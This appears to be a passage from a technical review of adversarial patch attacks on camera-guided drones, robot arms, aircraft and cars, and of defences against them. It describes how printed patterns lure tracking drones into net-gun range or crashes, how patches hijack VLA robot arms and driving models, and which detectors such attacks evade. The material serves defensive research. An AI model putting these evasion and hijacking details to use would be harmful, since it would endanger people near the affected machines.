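| Independent sensor | A direct measurement of what the pattern falsifies | A small drone that judges distance only by camera |
| Memory | Objects that stay where they were | A drone following a moving person |
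| Stopping or a fallback | A safe state and time to reach it | A fixed-wing aircraft in flight |

Some defences could carry over because they require little of the machine. AD², which detects disturbed camera images, doesn't need bounding boxes around objects, but nobody has shown that it detects printed patterns. The check for ambiguous matches between two stereo cameras should work on any machine that uses such cameras to measure distance. Adding sensors isn't a general solution, because systems that combine them can be fragile. In their survey of robots and vehicles, Li and colleagues list this fragility among the problems researchers have overlooked.

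Machines also differ in how long they can wait. A robot arm working over a table can often pause for several seconds, while a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m every second.

### A drone that keeps a person the same size

Drones that follow a person use a rule much like braking by box height. The drone records the size of the box around the person at the start, then flies forwards or backwards to keep the box at that size. If a pattern shrinks the box to a fraction $r$ of its proper size, the drone settles at a distance of

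$$d = r\,d_0$$

where $d_0$ is the distance it was meant to keep. Halving the box brings a drone from 12 m to 6 m. *FlyTrap*, the study of the patterned umbrella, also describes a pattern that shrinks the box more as the drone approaches, so $r$ keeps falling and the drone keeps coming.

The researchers flew three commercial drones ten times each against a simpler umbrella pattern. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 m away came within 9 m, the range of a net gun, in six flights and within 6 m in three, but never crashed. A DJI Neo crashed in six flights and a HoverAir in eight. The researchers suspect that the Mini has a check on its tracker that the two lighter drones lack. But those two follow from only about 2 m away, so they had much less room for error.

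These flights show how the attack affects real drones with their makers' safeguards. The researchers tested extra defences, mainly from research on cars, only on recorded video and in simulation. PercepGuard, which checks whether a box moves like the object it is supposed to contain, rarely raised a false alarm on the drone videos but missed nearly all the attacks adapted to evade it.

VisionGuard, another defence designed for vehicles, predicts how the machine should move from its recent movements and raises an alarm if the prediction is wrong. In a drone simulator, it failed to detect the attack at any alarm threshold tried, even those so strict that ordinary tracking set off the alarm. The test was small, with about 130 measurements per flight, but the result is easy to explain because VisionGuard is designed to detect erratic movement and a drone that is lured closer flies smoothly.

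Automatic emergency braking with its own radar protects a car, which suggests that a separate distance sensor could prevent the drone crashes by enforcing a minimum gap. Preventing a crash would not prevent capture, because the net gun works from 9 m. To prevent capture too, the sensor would have to measure the distance to the person and keep the drone further back.

The defences with proofs don't carry over directly to drones that follow a person, because the proofs cover labels and boxes in single images. *FlyTrap* reports no known certified defence or adversarial training for the kind of tracker these drones use. One existing defence cleans each image in repeated steps, but it is slow, and a drone that processes too few images per second may lose the person.

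Defences for small drones are also difficult to compare. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) reports that the field has no standard benchmark that includes physical attacks, and that evaluations rely on collections of unaltered images such as VisDrone and COCO.

### Somewhere safe to go

A car can often stop when its software detects a problem. A drone with rotors can hover, but only while it has battery left and can track its position, and indoors it may be tracking its position with the same camera that has failed. Someone could also catch it with a net while it hovers.

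*Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (2026) describes a recovery method for drones that navigate by camera and motion sensors. When the camera goes blank for several seconds, the drone brakes and briefly retraces its path before continuing. This adds about 9 to 14 seconds to the flight. The researchers say real use would require obstacle avoidance and tests in physical flight. Retracing might also help if a patterned wall disturbed the camera from only one part of the route. But a print that misleads the software may be harder to detect than a blank image, because the camera's picture may still look normal.

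A drone may also be able to land. FORTRESS, the system in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), looks for roofs where a drone could land and works out what to avoid, such as construction work or hot surfaces. It does this slow reasoning during normal flight, so the landing places are ready when a monitor raises an alarm. The researchers tested it in CARLA and on a real drone, showing that a drone can prepare a safe state in advance. However, it still depends on the monitor, which might never raise an alarm for the umbrella.

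*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes a defence against false satellite positions. Software compares the drone's reported altitude with the altitude its commands should have produced, and navigates by the prediction if the two disagree. This check would not detect the umbrella attack, because the drone flies forwards as commanded. Only the size of the box around the person is wrong, and a model of flight can't predict how large a person should look.

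### A robot arm without boxes

Many recent robot arms use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into movements. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. An image encoder divides the picture into small squares and converts each into a list of numbers. A language encoder converts the words into lists of numbers too. A large network then combines the two and outputs the next movement as a list of numbers, some of which give the direction the hand should move.

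Such a model gives no labelled boxes or distances, so a check like PercepGuard has nothing to examine. Retraining is still possible. Xu and colleagues retrained only the image encoder, using patches designed to disrupt it. They minimised

$$\alpha\,\|E(v) - E_0(v)\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|E(v_{\text{patch}}) - E_0(v)\|^2$$

where $E_0$ is the original encoder, $E$ the retrained one, $v$ a clean picture and $v_{\text{patch}}$ the same picture with a patch. The first term preserves the encoder's output on clean pictures. The second makes it describe an attacked picture as though the patch were absent. The researchers gave the terms equal weight, updated the patch throughout training, and regularly restarted it from random noise so that the encoder would not learn just one pattern.

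They tested the model OpenVLA on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with patches covering about 5% of the image. The table shows the percentage of task attempts that failed before and after retraining. The retraining used the EDPA attack but not UADA, an earlier attack.

| Tasks | No patch | EDPA patch | UADA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 → 17.9 | 100 → 39.4 | 98.9 → 65.4 |
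| Object | 12.0 → 17.3 | 100 → 58.6 | 92.5 → 58.8 |
| Goal | 26.9 → 22.8 | 100 → 73.9 | 98.6 → 91.6 |
| Long | 48.1 → 49.0 | 100 → 91.2 | 99.6 → 97.4 |

Retraining therefore partly carries over to robot arms. It helped a lot on the shorter Spatial and Object tasks, even against UADA, but hardly at all on the long tasks, where an arm has more chances to make a mistake that ruins the task. A patch of random noise had raised the average failure rate from 25% to 47%, and retraining brought it back to 27%. So part of the original weakness was to any strange object in view, and retraining fixed that part much more easily. The main tests do not appear to include an attack redesigned for the retrained encoder.

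Models with a second camera on the arm's wrist resisted the attack better without retraining. EDPA raised the average failure rate by 75 percentage points for OpenVLA, but by only 62 for OpenVLA-OFT and 31 for π0, which both use a wrist camera. The models also differ in other ways, so the camera may not fully explain the gap. Still, a wrist camera has a very different view from a fixed one, unlike the car's side camera in the stop-sign test. Xu and colleagues gave each camera its own patch, but a single print on a table would have to work in both views.

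### Using the arm's own attention

A defence that finds and masks a patch doesn't need bounding boxes. In *RECLAIM*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested one such defence, PAD, on OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator. Under the UADA attack, the robot arm failed all 240 attempts without PAD and completed 98 with it. This is direct evidence that a defence developed for object detectors can help a robot arm, but PAD took 2.4 seconds per movement, even after the researchers sped it up.

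With their own defence, the robot arm completed 127 of the 240 attempts. The defence uses the model's attention, a set of weights that show how strongly the model draws on each part of the image. A patch tends to attract attention, but so do the arm and the object it is about to pick up. The software uses the angles of the arm's joints to calculate where the arm appears in the image, and discounts the attention there. It then treats the areas with the strongest remaining attention as possible patches.

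Next, the software tries nine edits on each suspect area, including blurring it, painting it grey and filling it in from its surroundings. It gives priority to edits that greatly reduce the model's attention to the area and increase its confidence in its next movement. A different kind of edit must also leave the model's attention to the rest of the scene much the same. The software keeps the chosen edit for up to 20 movements, then searches again and reconsiders edits that worked earlier. When the researchers removed this memory, so that the software searched afresh at every movement, the success rate fell from 53% to 4%.

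The average delay was 0.55 seconds per movement, about twice that of the undefended arm, but every full search took 5.9 seconds. An arm can usually wait that long, while a car at 50 km/h would travel 81 m in that time. The method also relies on the machine seeing its own body in a predictable place, so it helps little when a car or drone looks outwards.

With no patch, the defence hardly changed overall success, which was 54 of 80 attempts with it and 55 of 80 without it. But success on the long tasks fell from 10 of 20 to 6 of 20. It also fell in a larger sample of long tasks with a harmless grey square, from 32 of 60 without the defence to 17 of 60 with it. The software was probably editing parts of the scene that the arm needed.

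The defence also helped much less on a second VLA model, NORA. The attack cut NORA's success rate from 61% to 37%, and the defence raised it only to 40%. Zhu and colleagues used patches made in advance, so no attacker tried to keep the model's attention spread out or to make the patch look like part of the arm. The second tactic is plausible, since Xu and colleagues noticed that their patches already resembled robot arms.

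Natural-looking patches are another hard case. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes how to use a diffusion model to make patches that cause a robot arm to perform a movement the attacker has chosen. The attacker needs either access to the model's internals or the ability to submit images and instructions and observe the resulting movements. PAD might miss such a patch. A defence based on attention could still find it if it draws attention as strongly as a conspicuous patch does, but this has yet to be tested.

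### A proof about movements

PatchCleanser, which reads a sign under pairs of masks, accepts a label only if enough of the masked pictures give the same one. Two slightly different movements can both be right, so exact agreement is too strict for an arm. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, replace it with a tolerance. The software computes a movement $A_i$ with one mask in place, then adds each second mask in turn to get $A_{ij}$. It accepts $A_i$ if

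$$d(A_{ij}, A_i) \le \tau\,Q_{ij} \quad \text{for every second mask } j$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two movements, $Q_{ij}$ is nearly the largest difference that this pair of masks causes when nobody is attacking, and $\tau$ sets the tolerance. If the patch is within the size limit, one of the second masks covers it completely. The accepted movement must therefore be close to one computed without any of the attacker's pixels, however the patch looks.

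This proves that the movement is consistent but does not guarantee that the arm will succeed. The arm must also be able to do the task with two masks over its view. In simulation, the model π0.5 with the defence completed 91% of attempts under patch attacks, and 77% of attempts both succeeded and passed the check at every decision.

The team also tested π0.5 on a real arm with a physical patch, ten times in each condition. The arm succeeded nine times without the patch, four times with it, and six times with both the patch and the defence. Only three of those six successes passed every check. A gain of two successes in ten trials could easily be chance, so the real-arm results support the defence much less strongly than the simulator results do.

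The researchers chose the tolerance $\tau$ so that at least half of attempts with no attacker should pass every check. An arm that stopped whenever a check failed might therefore stop in up to half of those attempts. A larger tolerance would reduce these stops but allow the certified movements to differ more from the safe ones.

Running the model so often also takes time. One tested setting uses 64 masks, so even if the first mask passes, the software needs 66 runs for each decision. Zhu and colleagues measured 0.27 seconds per run for OpenVLA, so each decision would take about 18 seconds without parallel processing. A patch can also exceed the size limit during a movement. If a wrist camera approaches a patch from 40 cm to 10 cm, the patch becomes four times as wide in the image and may outgrow the masks just as the hand reaches the object.

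### Runways and taxiways

Runway markings give aircraft that steer by camera an advantage. A runway's dimensions are known, like the height of a stop sign, and it has several points to measure.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) warns that a network's estimate of its own uncertainty can be wrong in unusual conditions, so it may report high confidence while misguiding the aircraft. The researchers therefore adapted RAIM, a check used in satellite navigation. A receiver often has more satellite signals than it needs to find its position, so RAIM can test whether they all agree.

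A similar calculation is possible for a runway. The aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, and the image coordinates of the runway's four corners give eight numbers, two more than necessary. If a pattern shifts one corner, the four will generally no longer fit any single viewpoint, and the software can raise an alarm. If the pattern shifts all four to match another real viewpoint, the check passes and the aircraft gets a false position. The check doesn't require examples of attacks, but the aircraft needs a fallback when the alarm sounds, such as climbing away and landing by other instruments.

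Stopping is easier on the ground than in the air. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) studies an aircraft that follows a taxiway's centre line. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from each image. The researchers simulated the task with a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot 4, in place of the aircraft. They used images from the simulator both to train the network and to calibrate how far its estimates could be wrong, so that a safety layer could allow for the error.

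The guarantee from such calibration holds only for images like the ones used to set it, so it does not cover a pattern on the taxiway chosen to cause unusually large errors. The proof for the robot arm holds whatever the pattern looks like, because the defence's masks remove it.

A defence could also compare the taxiing network's two outputs. An aircraft rolling at 5 m/s and pointing 5 degrees away from the line should move about 1.7 m sideways in four seconds. If the outputs show that angle throughout but no sideways movement, at least one is wrong. This check would catch a pattern that changes only the angle, but not one that changes both outputs in a way that keeps them consistent with each other.

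### A small car with an end-to-end driver

The hijacking study by Sun and colleagues comes closest to the original claim. In their attack, a screen on a lead vehicle draws the car behind it off its route. They tested it on end-to-end driving models and on a small physical car, which sent its camera images over Wi-Fi to a server running the model TCP. The attack changed the small car's steering as intended, but the researchers tested no defence on the car.

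They did test one defence, LGS, in CARLA, again with TCP. LGS smooths sharp detail, needs neither boxes nor retraining, and added only 10.7 milliseconds per image. Hijacks succeeded on 9 of 14 routes with LGS, compared with 13 of 14 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. LGS also protected the car less than those numbers suggest, because in four of the five failed hijacks the car followed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route before drifting away.

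The settings may explain why LGS did so little. The researchers blurred only the sharpest areas, using a Gaussian blur with a width of 0.2. If that width is in pixels, as is usual, the weight of each adjacent pixel relative to the central one is

$$e^{-1/(2 \times 0.2^2)} = e^{-12.5} \approx 0.000004$$

Such a blur would change each pixel by less than one brightness step out of 255. After filtering, the patch still had a gradient 10.3 times that of its surroundings. A stronger blur might have protected the car better or made it drive worse, so this test doesn't show whether LGS carries over to end-to-end models.

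Sun and colleagues suggest that future defences compare the camera with maps, satellite positions and motion sensors over a longer stretch of driving. A route check would suit this attack because it needs no boxes and a screen can't change the satellite position. A car that goes straight on at 30 km/h instead of turning left is 25 m past the junction after three seconds, which should be detectable even with a position error of several metres. The car could then stop at the next safe place and ask for help, but it would need a way to tell a hijack from an ordinary detour around a closed road.
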